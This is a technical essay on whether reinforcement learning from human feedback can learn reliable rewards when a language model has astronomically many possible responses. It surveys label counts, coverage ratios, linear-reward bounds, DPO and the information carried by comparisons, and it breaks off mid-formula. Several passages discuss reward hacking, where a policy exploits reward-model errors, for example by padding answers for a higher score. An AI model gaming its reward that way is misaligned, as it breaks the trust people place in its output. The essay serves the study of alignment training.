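# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback may struggle in high-dimensional output spaces

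## How preference-based fine-tuning works and how many outputs it must rank

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for one, such as writing a funny reply or a fair summary. People compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second network scores highly. RLHF is now a standard step in turning a large language model into a chat assistant.

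One worry about preference-based fine-tuning is that a language model can produce more distinct responses than anyone could list, while people can judge a few million at best. The learned score for almost every possible response therefore rests on no direct evidence. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) makes this case in detail. The arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to determine whether the trouble comes from the number of possible responses or from some much smaller quantity.

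### From comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving the learning algorithm the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and most tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time.

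Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text. Most later work copies the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The paper's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

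Ouyang and colleagues began with a model pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large body of internet text. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers used supervised training on about 13,000 prompts to teach the model to imitate them. The resulting model is the reference policy, and later training must keep the model close to it. "Policy" here means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

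The team then sampled several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. From these rankings a reward model learned to give any prompt and response a single score. It is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, one that outputs a number where the old layer produced next-token probabilities. To connect scores with choices, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

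$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $r$ is the reward. A gap of 1 in reward means that people pick the better response 73% of the time; a gap of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings work the same way. Training the reward model means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

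where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller passed over. Only differences enter the formula. Adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would leave the loss exactly where it was, so the score has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by hand.

The last stage needs no human labels. The policy generates responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes responses that score well more probable. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the updated policy's responses and repeat the process.

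### The objective and its optimum

Maximising the learned score and nothing else tends to produce nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the resulting objective is the standard one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the new policy $\pi$. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. An important one for what follows is that it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still valid.

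This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This follows from substituting $\pi^*$ back into the objective, which for each prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. This ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward.

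The exponential magnifies errors in the reward as much as real differences in quality. Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 in one of their summarisation tasks, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1. With these settings, if a reward model overrates a response by 0.3, the ideal policy gives that response about twenty times the weight it should, before normalisation.

$Z(x)$ has one term for every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly, and practical methods use approximations. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum on a toy task by reweighting many samples from the reference policy, but even there the computation became impractical once they allowed larger divergences.

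Both OpenAI teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as their reinforcement-learning algorithm for language. PPO samples responses from the current policy, estimates for each token whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, and adjusts that token's probability accordingly. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

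Best-of-N involves no further training of the policy. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its conventional KL value is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

and the derivation is short. Let $F$ be the fraction of reference responses that score below a given one. If no two responses tie, selection multiplies the probability of that response by $N F^{N-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the formula. Ties make the true value smaller. The growth is slow: choosing the best of 1,000 costs about 5.9 nats. Ziegler and colleagues let their PPO policy drift 10 nats on a sentiment task, which best-of-N would match only with some 60,000 samples per prompt.

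Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$, because both responses share a prompt. This leaves a loss on the policy itself, which ordinary supervised training can minimise on the same human comparisons. If the shortage of labels is a problem, it therefore affects DPO too.

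### Counting the responses

For text, the output space is the set of all token sequences up to some length. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens there are $|V|^T$ sequences of length $T$. Meta's Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a response of 500 tokens, a few paragraphs, is one of

$$32{,}000^{500} \approx 10^{2253}$$

Including shorter responses raises the total by about 0.003%. Identifying one 500-token sequence among all the possible ones takes $500 \times \log_2 32{,}000$, or about 7,500 bits of information, while a choice between two responses provides at most one bit.

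Even short outputs have a very large number of possibilities. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 continue each excerpt with only 24 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each excerpt still had about $10^{113}$ possible continuations.

Preference datasets, meanwhile, have grown much larger. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons collected by Meta, and 2,919,326 with open datasets included. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40 million preference pairs, of which a curated 26 million were used to train the main reward models. Human annotators worked only on the first stage, which gathered about a million pairs. Models did all the later labelling and filtering.

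| Work | Judgements | What one judgement was | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 for style, up to 60,000 for summaries | best of four responses | 2 bits |
| Ouyang and colleagues | rankings for about 33,000 prompts | a ranking of four to nine responses | 4.6 to 18.5 bits |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | better of two, plus one of four grades of how much better | 3 bits |
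| Liu and colleagues | 26 million, mostly by models | better of two responses | 1 bit |

The last column is calculated from the number of possible answers and assumes a labeller who never errs and never gives a predictable answer, so real labels carry less information than it shows. Even under these assumptions, all of Meta's own comparisons together contain only enough bits to specify fewer than 600 responses of 500 tokens each.

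Even if all 52 million responses in the 26 million pairs answered a single prompt, they would make up only about one part in $10^{2245}$ of the possible 500-token answers. Growth in the datasets makes little difference at this scale. The number of judgements grew about 5,000-fold, from 5,000 in 2019 to 26 million in 2025, but making the response just one token longer multiplies the number of possible sequences by 32,000.

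Counting pairs also overstates how much information the labellers contributed. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but many are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep all the pairs from one prompt together.

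Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their training data, but the resulting reward model was no better than the one they had started from. About 290,000 pairs from their curated mixture, however, were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times larger. If the number of labelled responses were the main constraint, adding 12 million pairs should have improved the reward model.

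### The argument in four premises

With the counts in place, the argument against RLHF in large output spaces runs as follows.

1. A model can produce vastly more responses than anyone could list.
2. People label very few of them.
3. Each label is one judgement on a whole response.
4. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that nobody labelled.

The conclusion is that the reward model is unreliable just where the policy ends up, and that training exploits its mistakes.

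The number of possible outputs follows arithmetically from the vocabulary size and the response length. Labels are few compared with $10^{2253}$, but the claim that they are too few to learn what people want is empirical and much more contestable. Similarly, it is a theorem that a two-way choice conveys at most one bit, but researchers have to measure how much less real labellers convey and how much it hurts that labels don't distinguish between parts of a response.

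Where optimisation leads is an empirical question, and the evidence varies by task. Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting all labels at the start, on the original model's responses, with collecting them continuously, on the changing policy's responses. The choice made no difference on the style tasks. For summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels, although results varied considerably between runs. Meta's researchers collected comparisons in weekly batches, reasoning that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if the policy changes and the labels are not updated.

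Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if what a reward model learns from labelled responses fails to generalise to the rest. Chaudhari and colleagues recognise this, and argue that labels covering a tiny share of prompts and responses leave the reward underdetermined, because many functions fit the data perfectly but disagree elsewhere. That is true, but the same could be said of almost any machine learning. There are roughly $10^{362{,}500}$ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, yet networks learn to classify photographs of that size from about a million labelled examples.

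However, an image classifier is usually tested on photographs much like those in its training set, not on pictures chosen to fool it. RLHF optimises the policy against the reward model, so it can find outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. The argument therefore depends far more on how the policy moves and how the reward model generalises than on the exponent.

### Three quantities called "dimension"

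Much of the disagreement arises because people use "high-dimensional" to mean different things. One meaning is the number of possible sequences, $|V|^T$, or its logarithm, which grows in proportion to the length $T$. The argument above uses the number of sequences.

The number of features on which the reward depends also matters. Suppose the reward has the form $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. Learning the reward then means learning $d$ weights, however many responses exist. If people cared only about politeness and brevity, and $\phi$ measured both, two weights would be enough to score all $10^{2253}$ responses. Real reward models are not this simple, but the one in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments started as a random linear function of the 1,280 numbers in GPT-2's final layer.

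The third candidate is the number of adjustable parameters in the network. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and rankings for 33,000 prompts, which would be far too little data if each parameter needed its own piece of evidence. Yet when they trained reward models on rankings from some labellers and tested them on rankings from others, the models predicted the unseen labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. The test did not cover responses from a heavily optimised policy, but it does rule out parameter count as a simple guide to how many labels a reward model needs.

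Knowing the effective dimension, the number of independent directions that affect a reward or a policy update, would settle whether high-dimensional outputs are a problem. It could be small even when the other numbers are huge. Christiano and colleagues made a similar assumption in a 2017 footnote, where they said that the intended policy occupied a low-dimensional surface within their high-dimensional state spaces.

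In an early test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human with a sentiment classifier, which always chose the most positive of four continuations, and asked how many such choices a reward model needed. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the trained policy did nearly as well as one with direct access to the classifier's score, even though there were $10^{113}$ possible continuations. But sentiment is easy to learn, and the continuations were only 24 tokens long. On summaries of up to 75 tokens, judged by people, training with 60,000 labels produced a model that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because labellers found copying quick to check. Summaries are both longer and harder to judge than the sentiment continuations, so comparing the two tasks does not isolate the effect of length.

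## What a reward model can learn from comparisons of very few responses

Chaudhari and colleagues express the shortage of labels as two ratios. Context coverage, $\kappa$, is the number of prompts that received feedback divided by the number of possible prompts. Output coverage, $\rho$, is the number of responses that received feedback divided by the number the model could give to those prompts. Both are very small, given the counts in the previous section.

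To isolate the effect of coverage, we can assume that feedback reveals the exact reward of every labelled response and that the reward model is flexible enough to reproduce all these values. Learning the reward is then a regression problem, which means fitting a function to known points. The model has zero error on the labelled responses, but the labels don't limit its error on the rest.

Chaudhari and colleagues point out that almost all the functions that fit the comparisons differ from the true reward. They infer that reward models often misjudge unfamiliar responses, and they consider this one of the main causes of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what people wanted. A later section covers the measurements of these errors. But training doesn't pick a fitting function at random, and the two ratios don't measure how well the network generalises.

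### Two features that always appear together

Comparisons can leave even a very simple reward underdetermined. Suppose that people care about at most two features of an answer, whether it gives a source and whether it is long, and that the reward is a weighted sum of the two. In every labelled pair, one answer is long and gives a source, while the other is short and gives none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller picks the sourced answer is $\sigma(\theta_{\text{source}} + \theta_{\text{length}})$. If labellers pick it 88% of the time, the two weights add up to about 2, but the labels don't determine how that total is split between them.

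| Weights (source, length) | Long with source beats short without (labelled) | Long without source beats short without (never labelled) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0, 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 5, −3 | 88% | 5% |

A million more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum of the length and source weights more precise, but leave the individual weights as uncertain as before. Gradient descent starting from zero would set both weights to 1, since every pair changes them equally. If people wanted only sources, the reward model would still reward length as much as sources, and a policy could raise its score by padding its answers. Comparing long unsourced answers with short unsourced ones would separate the two weights.

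The failure in this example happens because the two features never vary separately in the labelled pairs. There are only four kinds of answer here, and the failure would be the same whether the model could write four strings or $10^{2253}$.

### Why counting sequences proves too much

The coverage ratios would be decisive if the reward model were a table with a separate entry for each response and no connection between entries. Each comparison links two entries, and the table can rank two responses only if a chain of comparisons joins them. Ranking $N$ responses would therefore take at least $N-1$ comparisons, which is infeasible for $N = 10^{2253}$. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats such a table as a special case in which each response has its own feature.

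In practice, reward models apply what they learn from one response to similar ones, as the image classifiers in the previous section do with photographs. Whether learning succeeds therefore depends on how much structure the reward has and whether the labels reveal it, not on the number of possible sequences.

Smoothness alone does not let a reward model learn from few samples. Suppose the reward depends on $d$ features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and we know only that it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 divides this space into $10^d$ cells. A reward that is flat except for a bump of height 0.05 in the middle of one cell satisfies the smoothness condition, and no sample from outside that cell can reveal the bump. Ruling out all such bumps takes a sample in every cell, which is a hundred samples for two features, ten billion for ten, and $10^{1280}$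 for the 1,280 numbers in GPT-2's final layer.

A linear reward on the same 1,280 numbers has 1,280 weights. Exact reward values for 1,280 responses with linearly independent features would be enough to solve for every weight. The exponential is therefore a danger for rewards with very little structure, and its exponent is the number of features. Real preferences presumably lie between these extremes, but most of the theory is about linear rewards.

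### Error rates for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues take the features $\phi$ as fixed and known. In a language model they would usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed. Only the weights $\theta$ remain to be learned, and the method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the labellers' choices most probable. This is the same loss that Ouyang and colleagues minimised. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate $\hat\theta$ after $n$ comparisons satisfies

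$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the true weights and $c$ is a constant. The number of possible responses does not appear, and the result allows it to be infinite. For a given accuracy, the labels required grow in proportion to the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many labels.

The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of reward differences that the model allows. It shrinks exponentially as that range widens, because when one response wins almost every time, another win gives little information about the size of the gap. If the largest possible gap rises from 1 to 7, so that the better response wins 99.9% of comparisons instead of 73%, the number of labels in the bound rises nearly 47,000-fold. This is a worst case, but it shows that a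 bound linear in $d$ can still be very large.

The symbol on the left matters even more. Its square is

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot\big(\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')\big)\Big)^2$$

which is the average squared error in the predicted reward difference over the $n$ pairs that people actually compared. In the example of sources and length, all four rows of the table have zero error by this measure whichever row is the truth. The theorem guarantees accuracy on the kinds of difference that labellers saw, and it is silent about the others.

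To draw conclusions about the trained policy, Zhu and colleagues must also assume that the labelled comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses. A coefficient $\Lambda$ is larger when this coverage is worse. For problems with a given $\Lambda$, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, so no algorithm can remove the dependence on $d$ without further structure in the reward. A more cautious version of maximum likelihood matches this rate.

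These results all assume that the features stay fixed, but Ouyang and colleagues kept training the network beneath the final layer. For smooth but nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove only a weaker bound, with a term that stays above zero however many labels are collected, and they leave open how to remove it. The linear results therefore show that a huge output space is compatible with learning from few labels, but not that a neural reward model achieves this.

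### A failure with only four responses

Zhu and colleagues also construct a case where ordinary maximum likelihood produces a bad policy no matter how much data it is given. The case has one prompt and four possible responses, called A to D here. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, but the last weight has no effect because its feature is zero for every response.

| Response | Features | True reward |
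|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Labellers compare A with B $n-1$ times, and B with C once. Since A and B differ only in the second feature, the many comparisons fix its weight close to 0.1. The weight of the first feature depends on the single comparison of B with C. B is one point worse than C, but under the Bradley–Terry model a labeller picks B about 27% of the time.

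When that happens, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, because this makes the single judgement more probable and no other label contradicts it. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response then chooses A or B, both of which are at least one point worse than D. Even a million more comparisons of A with B would not help, and the expected loss never falls below 0.1.

The cautious method, which the paper calls pessimistic, takes the set of all weights that are reasonably consistent with the labels and scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set would give it. A and B score badly because the weight of their first feature could easily be very negative. The uncertainty about D depends only on the well-measured second feature and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With enough comparisons, the pessimistic policy chooses D, and its loss falls at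 the same rate.

The coverage ratios are a poor guide here. $\kappa$ is 1 because there is only one prompt, and $\rho$ is 75% because three of the four responses have labels. Maximum likelihood can still choose A or B, both of which are labelled. The pessimistic method correctly picks D, which is unlabelled, because comparisons of other responses had measured the feature that makes D good.

Zhu and colleagues present their result as a rationale for the KL penalty in practical RLHF, since the penalty also keeps the policy near familiar responses. Their own algorithm does not transfer directly to neural networks. The KL penalty resembles their method only loosely, because it depends on how probable a response was under the reference policy, not on which comparisons people made. If the reference policy gave all four responses equal probability, the penalty would treat A and D the same. A later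 section considers how far the reference policy makes up for missing labels.

### When the training prompts miss part of the feature space

With thousands of features, a dataset is unlikely to cover every direction well. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to the policy in that case. It leaves out the reward model and assumes that the true reward is linear in known features and available for every response. The policy is trained on $n$ prompts to maximise this reward with a KL penalty, then judged on new prompts. The analysis therefore concerns $\kappa$ and has little to do with $\rho$.

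They begin with full coverage, where the features of the policy's responses vary in every direction with variance at least $\sigma$, averaged over prompts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, training then has the true weights as its only stationary point (the only place where the gradient vanishes) if

$$n \;>\; \frac{128\,B^4}{\sigma^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + d\,\log\frac{432\,R\,B^5}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

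Here $B$ is the maximum length of a feature vector and $R$ is the radius of the region in which the weights may lie. The requirement is explicitly linear in $d$, and $\sigma$ also depends on $d$. A vector of length at most $B$ has a total variance of at most $B^2$ across $d$ directions, so $\sigma$ is at most $B^2/d$ and the first factor is at least $128\,d^2$. The threshold therefore grows at least as fast as $d^3$. For 1,280 features and rewards of ordinary size, it is trillions of prompts. That many prompts would suffice, and far fewer may be enough, but the number is too large for the guarantee to be of practical use.

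The more interesting result doesn't require full coverage. Li and colleagues instead assume what they call feature coverage, where the training prompts span a subspace containing nearly all of every feature vector, and the remainder shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Training can no longer identify all the weights, but the directions missing from the training data hardly affect any response. The policy's shortfall from the optimum is then of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues call this bound dimension-free.

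The bound does not contain $d$ explicitly, but its constant still depends on a dimension. The constant contains the largest variance along any covered direction divided by roughly the square of the smallest. If the prompts cover $k$ directions, the smallest variance is at most $B^2/k$, by the same sharing argument as before, so the constant grows at least in proportion to $k$. The bound is then no better than order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is the rate Zhu and colleagues found, with the number of covered directions in place of the number of features. This $k$ is a good candidate for the effective dimension, and it could be far smaller than $d$. The paper's experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 features. The shortfall shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in these simulations, but they do not show how large $k$ is for a language model.

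The assumptions limit how far this result applies to RLHF. The true reward is available, so there are no noisy labellers and no learned reward to exploit. The analysis also assumes that the feature vectors of the possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, which caps the number of responses at $d$. With GPT-2's 1,280 features, a prompt could have at most 1,280 responses, whereas GPT-2 can produce $10^{113}$ continuations of 24 tokens. Linear independence also means that a linear reward can give the responses any combination of scores, so knowing the scores of some responses to a prompt reveals nothing about the others. But if $\rho$ is tiny, a reward model has to generalise from labelled responses to similar ones.

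The gradient-based versions of the theorem are also far from practical. Stochastic gradient ascent needs about $n^4$ steps to keep the $n^{-1/2}$ rate. With the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, it would need nearly $10^{18}$ steps.

### When only a few features matter

A reward model needs fewer labels if most of the reward's weights are zero. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study a reward that depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features of the opening token. They compare a separate reward model with DPO, which learns from the same comparisons but stores the reward implicitly in the policy's probabilities.

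Their answers consist of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, and the reward is a sum $r_1(a) + r_2(a,b)$. A reward model needs to learn just these two terms. A policy has to choose $a$ before it knows $b$, so the score it must learn for the opening token is

$$q(a) = r_1(a) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r_2(a,b)/\beta}\right]$$

The second term measures how good the continuation is likely to be. It combines the reward with how likely the reference policy is to produce each continuation, so DPO may have to learn a function of all $d$ features even when $r_1$ depends on only a few.

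The squared error of a separate reward model can then fall to order $k\log d/n$, while that of DPO is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. The size of this advantage depends on $k$. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who found that an effective reward model on frozen features needed between 4.2% and 7.5% of its weights. With 1,280 features, $k$ is between 54 and 96, and $k\log d$ is between about 385 and 690. Ignoring unknown constants, the saving would be a factor of two or three, which is useful but much smaller than the gap between $\log d$ and $d$.

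The $k\log d/n$ rate holds for an estimator that searches over sets of $k$ features, which is generally impractical when $d$ is large. For the efficient alternative, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, the paper proves an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. This is larger than $d/n$ in the range where the lower bound on DPO applies, so it doesn't establish an advantage over DPO there. The main theorems don't extend directly to answers of three or more tokens, though the authors expect the same intuition to hold. In a simpler model, where the reward and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the same features of the whole response, the gap disappears.

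Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, some about which answer was better overall and some about which was safer. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward model outperformed the reward implicit in DPO on both tasks. This fits the theory but doesn't show that sparsity was the reason. A separate reward model also saves labels only if it can represent what people want. When Shi and colleagues froze most of the reward model's layers and left the policy fully trainable, an online version of DPO did better than RLHF.

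### Choosing which responses to compare

If labels are useful for the feature differences they expose, the choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Zhu and colleagues suggest next asking people about the pair whose difference in features the existing comparisons cover worst. In the example of sources and length, this would pick the long answer without a source. In the example with four responses, it would send B and C back to the labellers instead of asking about A and B again.

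Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, generate responses to a prompt as a tree, rather than independently as is usual. The responses share an opening and then branch, and the pairs for comparison come from the ends of the branches.

In their theory, every possible response is a point in a network. Links join responses that the pretrained model already treats as related, and each comparison adds another link. To judge how much better one response is than another, a reward model in effect follows the most reliable path between them, and uncertainty builds up along that path. The theory assumes that a trained network does this well. The path follows pretrained links within a cluster of similar responses and uses comparisons to cross from one cluster to the next.

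The remaining uncertainty in this theory depends on the number of comparisons and on how fast the uncertainty inside a cluster falls as the responses are divided into more clusters. The number of possible responses again has no direct effect. If the uncertainty inside a cluster falls as a power of the number of clusters, the overall uncertainty falls as a power of the number of comparisons. If it falls only with the logarithm of the number of clusters, the overall uncertainty falls much more slowly. In one such case, halving the overall uncertainty means squaring the size of the dataset, for instance from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million. A better version of the coverage argument is that a large output space is a serious problem if its responses don't fall into clusters that the pretrained model can recognise.

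The theory predicts that trees outperform independently written responses only when tasks are diverse and comparisons are scarce. When comparisons are plentiful, independently written responses do better on the same diverse tasks, and in the theory's remaining cases the two designs perform alike. Where trees do better, their advantage is a factor of $(\log n)^{1-\alpha}/\log\log n$ for $n$ comparisons, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the uncertainty within clusters falls. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 1.4 for 20,000 comparisons and $\alpha = 0.5$. For $\alpha = 0.8$ it is below 1, so a dataset of that size would be too small for the advantage to appear.

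Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with 7-billion-parameter models on conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summaries. For each task, they built one dataset of each design, with about 20,000 pairs per dataset, and used GPT-4 in place of human labellers. After PPO, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the tree-based reward model 74% of the time on conversation, 63% on mathematics and 58% on summaries. In a separate test on conversation, they used each reward model to pick the best response from samples of 4 to 512, then fine-tuned the policy on the chosen responses. The policy kept improving with larger samples under the tree-based reward model but barely changed under the other reward model.

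These are sizeable gains for the same number of labels, but GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, so learning GPT-4's quirks would count as an improvement. For pairs from a tree, the researchers also moved the shared opening into the prompt so that GPT-4 would focus on the part where the two responses differed. More accurate labels, rather than better coverage of the response space, may therefore explain why the tree-based reward model did better.

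## How much information human labels and reward scores carry

Each comparison gives a reward model very little information, however carefully developers choose the pairs. Critics of reinforcement learning make a similar complaint about its training signal, which is often a single number for a response of thousands of tokens. These shortages occur at different stages. The reward model learns about people's preferences from comparisons, and the policy then learns from the reward model's scores, receiving one per episode (one sampled response). Only the comparisons take human time, because the scores require only computation.

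### What one comparison can tell a reward model

Real labellers make mistakes, so their choices fall short of the one-bit limit. Suppose that both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, but labellers pick the worse response with probability $\varepsilon$. Their label $Y$ then conveys the following amount of information about $B$, the identity of the better response:

$$I(Y;B) = H(Y) - H(Y|B) = 1 - h(\varepsilon), \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

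$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees it, which is one bit here, and $h(\varepsilon)$ is the part of it that comes from labelling errors. For an error rate of 27%, which the Bradley–Terry model predicts when two rewards differ by 1,

$$h(0.27) = 0.27 \times 1.889 + 0.73 \times 0.454 \approx 0.84$$

so the label conveys about 0.16 bits, and it takes at least six such labels to match one faultless label.

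The error rate in real datasets is hard to determine. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two labellers disagree whenever exactly one of them errs, so if they err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 16% of the time, and a label conveys 0.36 bits. Errors may also cluster on particular pairs. If half the pairs had an obvious winner and people chose at random on the other half, labellers would agree 75% of the time and the average label would convey half a bit.

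Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. At 0.16 to 0.5 bits each, they contain between 28 and 89 kilobytes of information about which response was better. The useful amount is smaller if some labels are redundant.

### Why more episodes add nothing about human preferences

People's preferences $H$ reach the policy $\pi$ through a chain: first the labels $D$, then the reward model $\hat r$. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing a message can lose information about its source but never add any. With $n$ two-way comparisons, therefore,

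$$I(H;\pi \mid \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; I(H;\hat r \mid \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; I(H;D \mid \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; n \text{ bits}$$

Running more training episodes cannot give a policy more information about people's preferences than the human labels provided. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this point about preference fine-tuning in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and ask why developers should train a reward model at all. They prove that if reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards, and optimisation is exact, RLHF gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons.

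In practice, training with a separate reward model and fresh samples usually works better. Swamy and colleagues find the most support for the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. The reward model learns a simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule. The episodes add no information about human preferences, but they provide the computation needed to find a good policy, much as solving a sudoku adds no clues but works out the solution.

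The inequality applies only if no new information enters the chain. New comparisons collected during training add information, as does a developer who reads the policy's answers and changes a setting. The inequality also limits only what the labels add to the reference policy, which has already learned a great deal about what people like from its pretraining text and the written demonstrations. A chat model can therefore suit people far better than it could if the 89 kilobytes from the labels were its only information about their preferences.

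The number of labels does not limit how much the policy can learn about the reward model. A reward model also contains information unrelated to preferences, such as traces of its random initialisation and of accidental patterns in the labelled pairs. The policy can learn this information too from extra episodes.

### The claim that reinforcement learning is starved of information

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared how much information a machine gets from different learning signals. In reinforcement learning, he said, it occasionally receives a single number scoring its performance. An ImageNet label picks one of 1,000 categories, so it carries just under 10 bits ($\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$). Predicting the next part of a video would provide far more information, because the machine could check its prediction against the entire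 clip. LeCun concluded that reinforcement learning can't teach anything very complicated without a huge number of trials. His example was a driver with no model of the world, who has to go over a cliff thousands of times before learning to avoid it. He argued that people learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already know how objects behave. A pretrained language model also starts with a lot of background knowledge, so his argument applies mainly to learning from scratch.

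John Schulman, the lead author of the paper that introduced PPO, turned this into a calculation in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A basic policy-gradient method updates the model by

$$G = S \cdot A, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

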